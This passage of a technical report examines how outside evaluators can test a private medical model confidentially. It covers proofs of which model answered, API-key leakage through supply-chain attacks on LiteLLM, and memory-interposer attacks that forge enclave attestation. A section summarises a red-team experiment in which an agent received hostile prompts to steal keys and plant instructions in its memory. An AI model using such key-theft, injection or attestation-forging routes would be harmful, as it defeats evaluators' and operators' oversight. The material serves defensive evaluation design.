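A zero-knowledge proof addresses that last problem. Before the test, the hospital group publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the group to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the evaluator's prompt. The evaluator can check the proof without learning the weights.

Many proof systems turn the model's calculation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the verifier tests a claim at a point chosen at random from p possibilities, a false claim therefore passes with a probability of at most d/p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) chooses these points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, which makes cheating by luck impractical.

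Normally the hospital group creates the zero-knowledge proof of which model answered, and it needs the readable prompt to do so. Its pharmacists could therefore copy all 400 questions even if every proof were valid. Homomorphic encryption would hide the prompts, but it doesn't prove which model answered.

Proofs have recently become much more practical. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that hides the weights but not the architecture. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handled Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at about 110 tokens a second on one H100. This takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema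 que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. By default it proves a single token of the answer, which is enough when the answer is a multiple-choice letter.

Sable can prove a whole reply from an ordinary model, using 41 to 50 times as much computation as running the model. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they leak information about the weights. By Solberg's formula, T proofs reveal an expected fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2²²) of the encoded weights. The hospital group's 400 proofs would reveal about 1.4%, and about 19,000 would let someone reconstruct the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open-weight models.

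The table compares recent results. The last two columns matter more than the times because a double-blind test with a proven model needs a "yes" in both.

| System | Model and input | Time | Data sent | Hides prompts from the model owner | Proves which weights answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC (*FuseFSS*) | BERT-large, 128 tokens | 3.0 s | 2.4 GB, plus 37 GB of keys | Yes | No |
| Homomorphic encryption (You and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 25.3 s on eight GPUs | Encrypted prompt and result | Yes | No |
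| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s per request, in batches | 19 MB proof | No | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB proof | No | Yes |

FlashProve and Sable prove the output of an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The hospital group would have to give its doctors the integer version too, or the proofs would not cover the model they use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from models as companies normally serve them, but a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450.2 seconds.

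Some of the other published speeds are hard to check. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that, as of August 2026, outsiders had no way to rerun its tests. Software can also have errors even when the mathematics behind it is sound. Anthropic warns that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and code might not match exactly.

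Even so, this kind of proof would be useful without hidden prompts. The report on FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as technically tractable to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could then check that a company was still using the version that outsiders had tested.

### Long answers and agents

A multiple-choice question takes one pass through the model, which produces one letter. Under MPC, the two sides can compare that letter with the answer key inside the calculation and reveal only the total score. A written answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes, one after another, because each token depends on the ones before it. At the 12.27 seconds per pass that Rajore and colleagues measured for Llama2-7B, the answer would take about an hour.

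That is an upper estimate, because a model can store earlier calculations and reuse them, as *Cachemir* (2026) does under homomorphic encryption. But homomorphic systems are more efficient when they process a prompt's tokens together, because they can pack many numbers into each encrypted message. They probably lose much of this advantage when they generate one token at a time. Marking written answers is also harder if the evaluator may see only the score, because the model that marks them then has to run under MPC too.

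Agents are also hard to test this way because most tools need readable input. If the hospital's model looks up warfarin and amiodarone in the hospital's drug database, the database receives both names in plain text, and an administrator can guess the question. The evaluator could instead decrypt each request, run a copy of the tool on its own machine and send back an encrypted result. This would keep the question secret but add a round trip for every step, and it wouldn't work for a database that can't leave the hospital.

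With a zero-knowledge proof, the tools can work normally, but the proof covers only what the model wrote, not whether the drug database returned a genuine record. Length is also a problem. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and Solberg's longest proof, which took 397.5 seconds, covers 16,384. An agent that reads several long documents can easily exceed both.

### Proving only some of the answers

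The evaluator doesn't need a proof for every answer. It could run all 400 questions by a faster method, have the hospital group commit to the answers, and only then choose 20 at random for proof. If the group had used the wrong model throughout, the first proof would expose it. If it had falsified 40 answers, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × … × 341/381) ≈ 88%.

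At Sable's speed, 20 proofs would take about half an hour. The integer version would have to produce all 400 answers, not just the 20 to be proved, because an honest hospital group that used the ordinary version would probably fail the check. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. The group would also see the 20 questions unless the proving software ran inside an enclave. The secrecy of the questions would then depend on the chip, but the proofs could still expose a false answer even if somebody had broken into the enclave.

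Other methods check only part of each calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the owner commits to every intermediate value in a run, and the verifier checks the values along a random path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof by an older system. The check could miss a small change outside that path. Each check also reveals the weights along the path to the verifier, so the hospital group would want to limit the number of checks. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes checks built on MPC or homomorphic encryption, and notes that each choice is open to different attacks.

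Open-weight models allow a check that takes especially little computation. Suppose a server returns (16, 39) as the product of the weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) and the input (5, 6). The user has secretly picked random multipliers, say 7 and 2, and combined the rows in advance into 7 × (2, 1) + 2 × (3, 4) = (20, 15). The result passes because 20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190 and 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190. If the server had returned (16, 40), the second sum would have been 192 and the check would have failed.

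*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster version of this check that lets a laptop verify 7 to 15 tokens a second from a 400-billion-parameter model. The server does almost no extra work. But the user needs the weights to prepare the check, and could work them out anyway from the matrix multiplication results, all of which the server sends. The method would therefore suit an evaluator testing an open model on a rented server, but not one testing the hospital group's private model.

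For a private model, the evaluator could save homomorphic encryption for the questions it most wants to protect and run the others in an enclave. With a model the size of Llama-3-8B, 20 short encrypted multiple-choice questions would take under nine minutes on eight H100s.

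## Can API keys be kept from the test software and the model under test?

Enclaves and encrypted computation protect the weights and the questions, but most tests also need an API key. The hospital group's server should accept requests only with a valid key, because anyone who can send the model queries can try to extract patients' notes from it. Even if the key stays in the building, anyone there who copies it has the same access as the runner.

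The hospital group can keep the key from the model under test, even if that model can run commands. Keeping it from the runner is harder, because the runner has to send the server proof that it is allowed to submit questions. Malicious code inside the runner can steal that proof, whatever form it takes, but the hospital group can make the proof expire quickly and limit what it gives access to.

### Where keys leak

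Many programs receive their keys through environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Every library in the program can read these variables, and so can most programs it launches. If an agent's commands run in the same container as the runner, the agent can probably read the key too. Keys stored in configuration files can leak when people copy those files into backups and code repositories. Crash reports can contain keys as well as test questions.

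Logs can also leak keys, because engineers share logs when something breaks. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software call many companies' models through one interface. In March 2026, its developers reported a bug involving custom guardrails, the checks that customers add to screen requests. If a guardrail returned the whole request, the log could include the Authorization header, which carries the key. Administrators could then read keys in the spending logs, and so could anyone with access to the monitoring system.

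Leaks through the test runner's libraries are the hardest to prevent, because the libraries run with the runner's own permissions. Attackers exploited this twice in 2026, both times through LiteLLM. A test runner might well use LiteLLM or a similar library to call the model.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

In March, attackers obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build system. They uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python libraries. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, SSH keys and database passwords. It sent what it found to a domain that resembled the project's own.

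LiteLLM says the packages were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is probably the better figure because PyPI carried out the quarantine. In that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

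Later reports linked the attack to about 2,500 organisations, but SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of them were already exposed before the packages went online at the end of a five-day campaign.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that it was on PyPI for under two hours. Container images labelled "latest" and "main-stable" contained it for over two and a half hours. The malicious code was in Python's start-up files, so it ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never loaded LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, shell histories and the login files of AI coding tools.

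An unrevoked key let an attacker release a malicious version of LiteLLM. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes the project's own analysis. On 27 May, someone published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform. The team flagged the key, but it stayed valid. On 10 October, an attacker used it to get into the platform and take a GitHub token with access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens and used one to start the malicious release and the other to approve it.

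The October version would have passed a signature check by the hospital's IT department, because the project's real release system had signed it. Requesting libraries and images by their hashes would have prevented an automatic switch to the new version. PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", which means installing only packages that have been public for, say, three days. That would have avoided both attacks, though urgent security fixes need an exception. Default-deny egress would also have stopped March's malicious code from sending out the hospital's keys.

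### One question through four designs

Suppose the runner sends the hospital's model a question about warfarin. In the simplest design, the IT department puts the key in the runner's environment. The runner copies it into the Authorization header and sends the request over an encrypted connection to the model's server, which decrypts the request and checks the key. Anyone who can read the start-up file, the runner's memory or the server's memory can read the key, and the key may stay the same for months.

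The IT department can instead store the key in a local vault, a server that holds secrets and records who fetches them. The runner logs in to the vault, fetches the key and sends the request as before. This keeps the key out of a start-up file and lets the department change it in one place. But a malicious library in the runner can still read the key from memory, or use the runner's login to fetch it from the vault.

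A short-lived token removes the need for a permanent key. The system that starts the runner gives the runner a signed token identifying the job, and the model's server checks the token before answering. Malicious code can read the token as easily as it could read a key, but a stolen token works only until it expires and only on models the job may call.

With a gateway, the sandbox sends the warfarin question with a placeholder instead of the key. The gateway, a separate program, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the model. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* (2026) describes this arrangement in OpenShell, the company's software for running agents. The arrangement covers only calls to the model, so an agent could still read a password for the drug database if somebody left one in the sandbox.

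Runloop, which rents out sandboxes for agents, advertises that using its gateway takes a two-line change to a program. In the sample code, the gateway is at Runloop's web address, so Runloop would hold the real key. The hospital group should run its own gateway.

| Design | What the test software holds | Where a permanent key is readable | What malicious code in the test software gains |
|---|---|---|---|
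| Key in the environment | The permanent key | Start-up file, runner and model server | A key that works until somebody changes it |
| Local vault | A vault login, then the permanent key | Vault, runner's memory and model server | The key, and anything else that the login can fetch |
| Short-lived token | A token for one job | Nowhere, since the model needs no permanent key | Access to the job's models until the token expires |
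| Gateway | A placeholder or a gateway token | Gateway and model server | Use of the model through the gateway |

The hospital group can combine the last two designs by giving the sandbox a short-lived token for the gateway. This is safer than a fixed placeholder, which any other program on the network could copy.

### How EvalHub handles keys

EvalHub is open-source software that runs model tests on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. In June 2026, Red Hat published a guide to using it with protected models. EvalHub starts each test as a separate job. The user's login to EvalHub doesn't give the job access to the model, so a job without its own credentials starts normally and then fails when the model's server rejects its request.

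If the model runs on Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform in the same cluster, the job can use a token. An administrator first gives EvalHub's job account permission to use that model. Kubernetes then places a token for the account in each job's container, and the runner puts it in the Authorization header. A proxy beside the model checks with Kubernetes that the token is valid and the account has permission before forwarding the request. Kubernetes normally ties the token to the running job, so a stolen copy should stop working soon after the job ends.

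This suits the hospital group because nobody has to create or store a key. But the permission belongs to the account, and all jobs in the same EvalHub workspace appear to share one. If the hospital group allows that account to call both its prescribing model and a model that drafts discharge letters, a test of either model can reach both. Each outside evaluator should therefore have its own workspace.

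If a model accepts only a fixed key, the administrator saves it as a Kubernetes secret, and the job's settings contain only the secret's name. EvalHub gives the job the secret as a read-only file. Red Hat says that only the runner reads the key, not the control plane. Somebody who took over the control plane could presumably still start a job that used the key.

The runner and all its libraries can read the file that holds a fixed key, so Red Hat's conclusion that EvalHub can test any protected model "without exposing credentials" is too strong for fixed keys. The guide's sample command for saving a key includes the key itself, and command-line programs usually save typed commands in a history file. The malicious LiteLLM release in October collected those history files. The IT department should load the key from a protected file instead.

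### When the vendor receives the internal key

EvalHub keeps the key inside the cluster, but a relay may not. To start a test through Enkrypt AI's relay, the customer sends a request to the company's public API. The sample request in Enkrypt AI's documentation has a field for the headers that the internal model requires, including an Authorization header with a placeholder for the customer's internal key. A customer who follows the sample therefore gives the vendor the key to a model that has no public address.

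The documentation doesn't state whether customers have to fill in the field, or how the company stores the value.

A thief who stole the key from Enkrypt AI would still need access to the hospital's network to use it, for example through the relay. The hospital group can avoid this risk by pointing the relay at an internal gateway that adds the key, and by leaving the header out of the request if the service allows it. The gateway should then accept requests only from the relay's forwarding program.

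### Red Hat's test of agent isolation

In May 2026, Red Hat published an experiment by Roy Belio on how well different controls protect keys from an agent. Belio ran the agent program OpenClaw in three set-ups and gave it 91 hostile prompts in each, covering 15 kinds of attack. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt, which left the infrastructure's defences untested, so Belio used a modified version of Qwen3.5 that never refused.

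In the set-up without controls, the agent's tools ran in the same container as its main program, which had 22 sensitive environment variables. Belio then moved the tools to a separate container without keys and restricted its network access. The last set-up added a classifier model that screens prompts for attempts to override the agent's instructions.

| What the prompts attempted | No controls | Separate container and network rules | Classifier added |
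|---|---|---|---|
| Reading environment variables | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Reading the Kubernetes account token | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Reading other stored secrets | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaining control of the cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Misusing the agent's tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting instructions in the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

The samples are small, averaging six prompts for each kind of attack. If all six attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). The success rates for planting instructions rose when Belio added the classifier, probably by chance.

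The zero rates of key theft are more convincing than results from six prompts would normally be, because the separate container had no keys in it. The rates without controls are weak evidence about ordinary models, which might refuse. But refusal isn't dependable, since the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's database in July used stolen credentials.

Belio also found that the network rules let the sandbox contact any DNS server (a server that turns names into network addresses), and got a system file out by hiding it in lookups. The repaired rule allows only the cluster's own DNS servers. These may still pass lookups on to outside servers, so the hospital's sandbox should be able to look up only the few names it needs.

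### Misusing a key without seeing it

Moving the tools away from the keys did little to stop the agent from misusing the tools, and a gateway has the same limitation. An agent that can't read the key can still send requests, and the gateway will add the key to each one. The agent could ask the hospital's model thousands of extra questions to extract patients' notes, or run up a large bill. If the gateway also gives access to the grader, the agent could ask the grader for the right dose of warfarin.

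A gateway also puts many keys in one place. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the gateway's server. That access exposed every model provider key the gateway held. The gateway encrypted the keys in its database, but the secret needed to decrypt them was on the same server.

Researchers at Check Point found another flaw that let any user take over the gateway, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. They also found one that let a user redirect the gateway's requests to another server and capture the keys.

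LiteLLM has fixed these flaws and stressed that an attacker needed a valid gateway key to exploit the takeover flaw Check Point described. That is reassuring for most companies, but in an agent test the sandbox may hold such a key. The hospital group should therefore set up a small gateway for the test instead of using one that holds keys for the whole organisation. The gateway should send requests only to fixed addresses that the agent can't change.

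### Limits, separate keys and rotation

Limits matter because people often notice stolen keys late. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes an API key that an xAI employee published on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. The security company GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked 59 days later.

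The hospital's 400 questions need far less access. If each question takes one request and the IT department allows 10% extra for retries, the gateway can refuse everything after request 440. It can also limit the length of each answer, accept requests only for the prescribing model, and stop after three hours. A thief who stole the token halfway through could send at most 240 requests, and the runner would run out of requests early, which would alert the staff. The thief could still extract a few patients' notes, but the cap would limit how many. An agent that makes several calls per question needs a higher cap, which allows more misuse.

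About four and a half hours after the October release, the attacker was already testing which AI models the stolen cloud credentials could reach, according to The Vanguard USA. A three-hour token would have expired by then, but a key that the IT department changes every 90 days would probably still have worked.

The tested model and the grader should have separate keys. The gateway can then let the runner call the grader but block the agent from doing so. Separate keys also allow separate billing, and either side can cancel its own key without affecting the other's. If the evaluator pays for a grader outside the hospital, its key will be on the hospital's gateway, where administrators can read it, so the evaluator should create a new key for each run, with its own spending limit.

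Rotation means replacing a key and revoking the old one. If the key is stored in an environment variable, the IT department has to restart the runner to change it, which may interrupt a test. NVIDIA says a new key in OpenShell's gateway takes effect in all running sandboxes within about five seconds. LiteLLM's master key worked for 136 days after its publication because nobody completed the rotation. After each rotation, somebody should try the old key and confirm that the server rejects it. Short-lived tokens avoid this problem because they expire even if nobody revokes them.

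Egress rules should make the gateway the only way to reach a model. The sandbox needs to contact only the gateway and any approved tools, and the gateway needs to contact only the model and the grader. Runloop's sample network policy is looser, letting the sandbox contact all of GitHub as well as Anthropic and OpenAI directly. An agent that found another key could then call those two companies' models without the gateway limiting its spending or logging the calls.

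## Can a protected chip withstand the people who own the machine?

Gateways and expiring tokens protect a key from software, but an enclave has to protect the questions from the people who run the machine, which is harder. In a public cloud, those people work for a company that probably has no interest in 400 questions about drug doses. In a private network, they may work for the hospital group, which wants its model to pass and keeps the server in its own building, where staff can open the case unobserved. If the evaluator hosts the enclave instead, the hospital group has to worry that the evaluator's staff could get at its weights.

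Current enclaves won't withstand a determined owner. Researchers have broken nearly every server design with parts that cost between $10 and $1,000, and Intel and AMD reply that they never promised to stop someone with physical access to the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that chipmakers designed server enclaves for data centres whose operator provides the physical security, but many customers use them because they don't trust the operator.

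### Attacks on the memory

Among server enclaves, Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. All three encrypt data on its way to the memory modules, which plug into slots beside the processor.

This encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that writing the same data to the same address gives the same encrypted bytes until the key changes, so somebody who watches the traffic can learn to recognise certain values. The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor can't tell whether it is reading the latest value or an old one. Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs had stronger protection but covered only 512 MB of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection to cover a terabyte.

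The 2024 BadRAM attack used a memory module that reports a false size (SecurityWeek, *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*). Two addresses then lead to the same piece of memory, and an attacker can use one to reach protected data at the other. AMD issued firmware that checks the modules at start-up, CyberInsider reports. In 2025, some of the same researchers presented Battering RAM, which uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a module and its slot. They told The Hacker News (2025) that the board behaves normally during start-up and turns malicious later "with just a flip of a switch".

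The interposers in WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic, but both attacks recovered the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. WireTap took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, but worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory. TEE.fail works with DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts, while earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. This requirement would stop an opportunistic thief but not the hospital's IT department, which already has that control.

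The most important successor so far is *DDRop*, which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed in September. Their interposer board makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The board is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, whereas TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice. The researchers have published the board's design, so anyone copying it can skip most of the development work.

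| Attack | Access needed | Cost of parts | Products affected | What the researchers gained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | A memory module's settings chip; software is enough if the chip is unlocked | $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Changes to protected machines that still passed attestation | AMD issued firmware updates |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Motherboard | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Read and write access to SGX memory, which can expose signing keys | Out of scope |
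| WireTap (2025) | Inside of the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | An SGX signing key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Inside of the server, plus kernel control | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | An Intel signing key, and a program's private keys from an AMD enclave | Out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | One short visit, plus control of the server's software | $159 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, readable memory and false attestation reports; less on AMD | Out of scope |

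Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by repeating its 2021 statement that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against replay. It took the same position on the TEE.fail attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD doesn't plan to fix that attack either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies also consider DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

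This is consistent, and customers who read the small print were warned. It also means that machines already in use won't be fixed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the part of the chip that encrypts memory.

Newer Intel processors have an optional mode that checks memory integrity cryptographically, which Intel recommends as a defence against attacks like Battering RAM. It only partly defends against DDRop. With this mode on, De Meulemeester and colleagues could not read another virtual machine's memory, as they could in TDX's default mode, but they could still make a malicious virtual machine of their own pass attestation.

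### Attacks through software alone

An administrator could carry out some attacks from a desk, without opening the server. Four such attacks from 2026 affect AMD's enclaves.

In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which malicious start-up firmware stops an AMD processor from setting up a table that controls access to memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and let the host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model assumes that this firmware may be hostile, so the attack was in scope, and AMD issued updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another attack on the same part of the chip with similar results.

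StackWarp, disclosed in January, lets a host run its own code inside an enclave on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD had released the main patches in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports the fourth attack, which uses software to extract the secret seed from which AMD's older Milan processors derive their signing keys. This attack is harder to patch because anyone with a chip's seed could presumably also derive the keys for later, repaired firmware.

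### One machine's memory or a signing key

If an administrator reads the enclave's memory during the test, the hospital group gets the 400 questions, just as it would from an unprotected server. That is a serious loss for the evaluator, but the attack compromises only that machine. An enclave at another hospital would still protect whatever the evaluator sent there next.

A stolen signing key is worse because an attacker can use it to sign attestations for a machine that has no enclave. The key is also a small file that can be copied and used anywhere. TEE.fail lets an attacker read a user's data and return incorrect output while attestation still appears to succeed (The Hacker News, 2025). DDRop and Fabricked fall between these cases because they make a genuine chip sign a false measurement without extracting its key.

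The hospital group could also steal a key without touching the server that both sides had agreed on. It could buy another server of the same model, spend a month extracting the key in a workshop, and then present an ordinary computer as the enclave. Guards at the agreed site would not detect this, so the evaluator has to worry about other servers of that model too.

### Why a fresh challenge doesn't expose a stolen key

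The evaluator's key broker still refuses last week's report, because the nonce in it is old. But an attacker with the signing key has no need for an old report. They wait for the new nonce, n, create a key pair of their own with the public key pk′, copy the approved measurement, M, and sign a report in the usual form:

R′ = Sign(M, settings, H(n ‖ pk′)).

The report's nonce is fresh, which shows that somebody signed the report recently but not that a chip did. M is on the approved list, the settings are the ones the broker expects, and the certificates lead back to the manufacturer because the signing key came from one of its chips. The broker therefore encrypts the data key with pk′, and the attacker decrypts the questions on an ordinary server.

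Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own, so checking the GPU's report as well may not help.

Single-use data keys limit the theft to one run, but one run of the dosing test still exposes all 400 questions, and the broker's log would show nothing unusual. The attacker could also send back answers from a better model with a valid signature. If the evaluator were the thief, it could get the weights with one false report to the hospital group's broker, and stolen weights can't be changed the way a stolen password can.

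### Side channels and links between GPUs

Intel and AMD leave customers to deal with many side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses. *TDXRay* (2026), a study of what a host can still observe on TDX, notes that most deployments exclude such side channels from their threat model. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 side-channel attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory.

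Large models run across several chips, so the connections between chips need protection too. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypt these connections in confidential mode, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), but the host still manages the switches that connect the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer of a B300 system can't yet get attestation evidence of the switches' management software or routing tables. Encryption should limit what a badly routed message reveals, but the evaluator still has to trust part of the machine without being able to verify it. Research prototypes often assume these problems don't occur. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about models, explicitly excludes tapped memory and swapped GPUs.

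### Guarded rooms, seals and lists of machines

Every interposer attack requires physical access to the server, so the obvious defence is to keep the server in a locked room. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves are not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises customers worried about such an attack to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware in a controlled location. It still recommends enabling enclaves as an extra layer, because they make many attacks harder.

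That advice suits a company protecting its own data. In a model test, the side that needs protection doesn't own the hardware. The closest equivalent is a neutral data centre that neither the hospital group's staff nor the evaluator's can enter alone. The operator then has to be trustworthy, even with attestation. ANSSI found that no cloud company let customers check the whole start-up sequence of a confidential virtual machine, partly because the company supplies the first code that runs.

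The evaluator also has to know that the enclave is in the guarded room. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation identifies the code but not its location. They propose linking the enclave's report to a second security chip that has a certificate from the cloud company. Location matters because an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine. SC Media reports in *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented this.

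Sakurai's proposal is simpler. Each processor has a unique number that appears in its attestation evidence. The organisation that guards the machines signs a certificate for each approved number, and the broker releases keys only to chips on the list. This defeats the workshop attack, because the manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen signing key to the chip it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

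The list is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach that organisation's own machines. A list signed by the hospital group would therefore give the evaluator almost no assurance about a server in the hospital's basement. The evaluator should make its own list. Its inspector could open the server, look for extra boards, record the processor's number and put numbered seals on the case. The list would then stop the hospital group from using a key taken from another server, and the seals would show whether anybody had opened the inspected server.

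The hospital group might have extracted the key before the inspector arrived. The evaluator can avoid this by supplying the server or by having the inspector reset the keys, which Sakurai notes is possible on SGX machines. The supplier matters too. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that somebody could add an interposer while a server is in transit.

Seals don't prevent theft, and if an inspector finds a broken one in June, the questions may have been stolen as early as March. Seals are still necessary because the software may show no sign of tampering. In one DDRop demonstration, the researchers copied a virtual machine's memory and then restored the original data, leaving the virtual machine's attestation unchanged.

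### Patches and revocation

Installing patches promptly works against software attacks such as Fabricked and StackWarp, and the broker's firmware check enforces this. But researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025 and the public in April 2026. During those eight months, anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it on a machine that seemed fully up to date.

Sakurai notes that a manufacturer may take time to revoke a compromised chip's certificate, whereas an organisation that keeps its own list can remove a machine from it at once. Either way, someone has to know that the key was stolen, and a thief wouldn't report it. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted.

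### Whether the fear of being caught is enough

Rezabek and colleagues rely on deterrence. They treat the cloud company as a disinterested third party because they assume it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for a company that rents servers to thousands of customers and has no stake in the test, but it was weaker in the Gemini pilot, where Google owned both the cloud and the model.

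The same argument can apply to the model owner. If p is the chance of being caught, L the loss that follows and G the gain from cheating, then cheating doesn't pay when

p × L > G.

Suppose the evaluator inspects the server without notice after one run in five, and an inspector finds an interposer 80% of the time when one is present. The chance of catching it on a given run is then p = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the loss from being caught has to be more than 6.25 times the gain from cheating to deter it. For a hospital group it probably would be, because passing a dosing test dishonestly gains the group little, and a circuit board hidden in a sealed server is very hard to explain away, unlike a stray log file.

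Occasional inspection works best against somebody who has to keep cheating. An interposer that stayed in place through twelve monthly tests would have an 88% chance of being found, but a thief who wants the questions needs only one run and faces only a 16% chance. Without a list of approved machines, p is close to zero for a key extracted in a workshop, however often the inspector visits the data centre. An AI company with a profitable launch at stake also has a much larger G than the hospital group.

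| Defence | Against the model owner | Against a cloud company | Against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, guarded premises | Strong if the owner's staff can't enter | None, since the company holds the keys to the room | Weak, because a state can order the operator to open it |
| Seals and inspections | Good if the evaluator controls them | Good only if the company admits inspectors | Weak, because a state can practise on identical seals |
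| List of approved machines | Blocks keys taken from other machines | Useful only if somebody else keeps the list | Fails if the state can compel whoever keeps it |
| Revocation | Works after somebody discovers the theft | The same | Unlikely to help, since a state can keep a theft secret |
| Prompt patching | Stops known software attacks but not interposers | The same, and it also limits staff who can't enter the server room | Doesn't stop flaws that only the state knows |
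| Deterrence | Good if cheating gains little and inspections are real | Strong if the company has no stake in the result | Weak if the state can act in secret or lawfully |

States are the hardest attackers to defend against. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legally compelled access as one way an interposer could get into a server, and the operator might be forbidden to tell its customers. ANSSI notes that enclave security assumes an honest manufacturer and supply chain, which also excludes state-level attackers.

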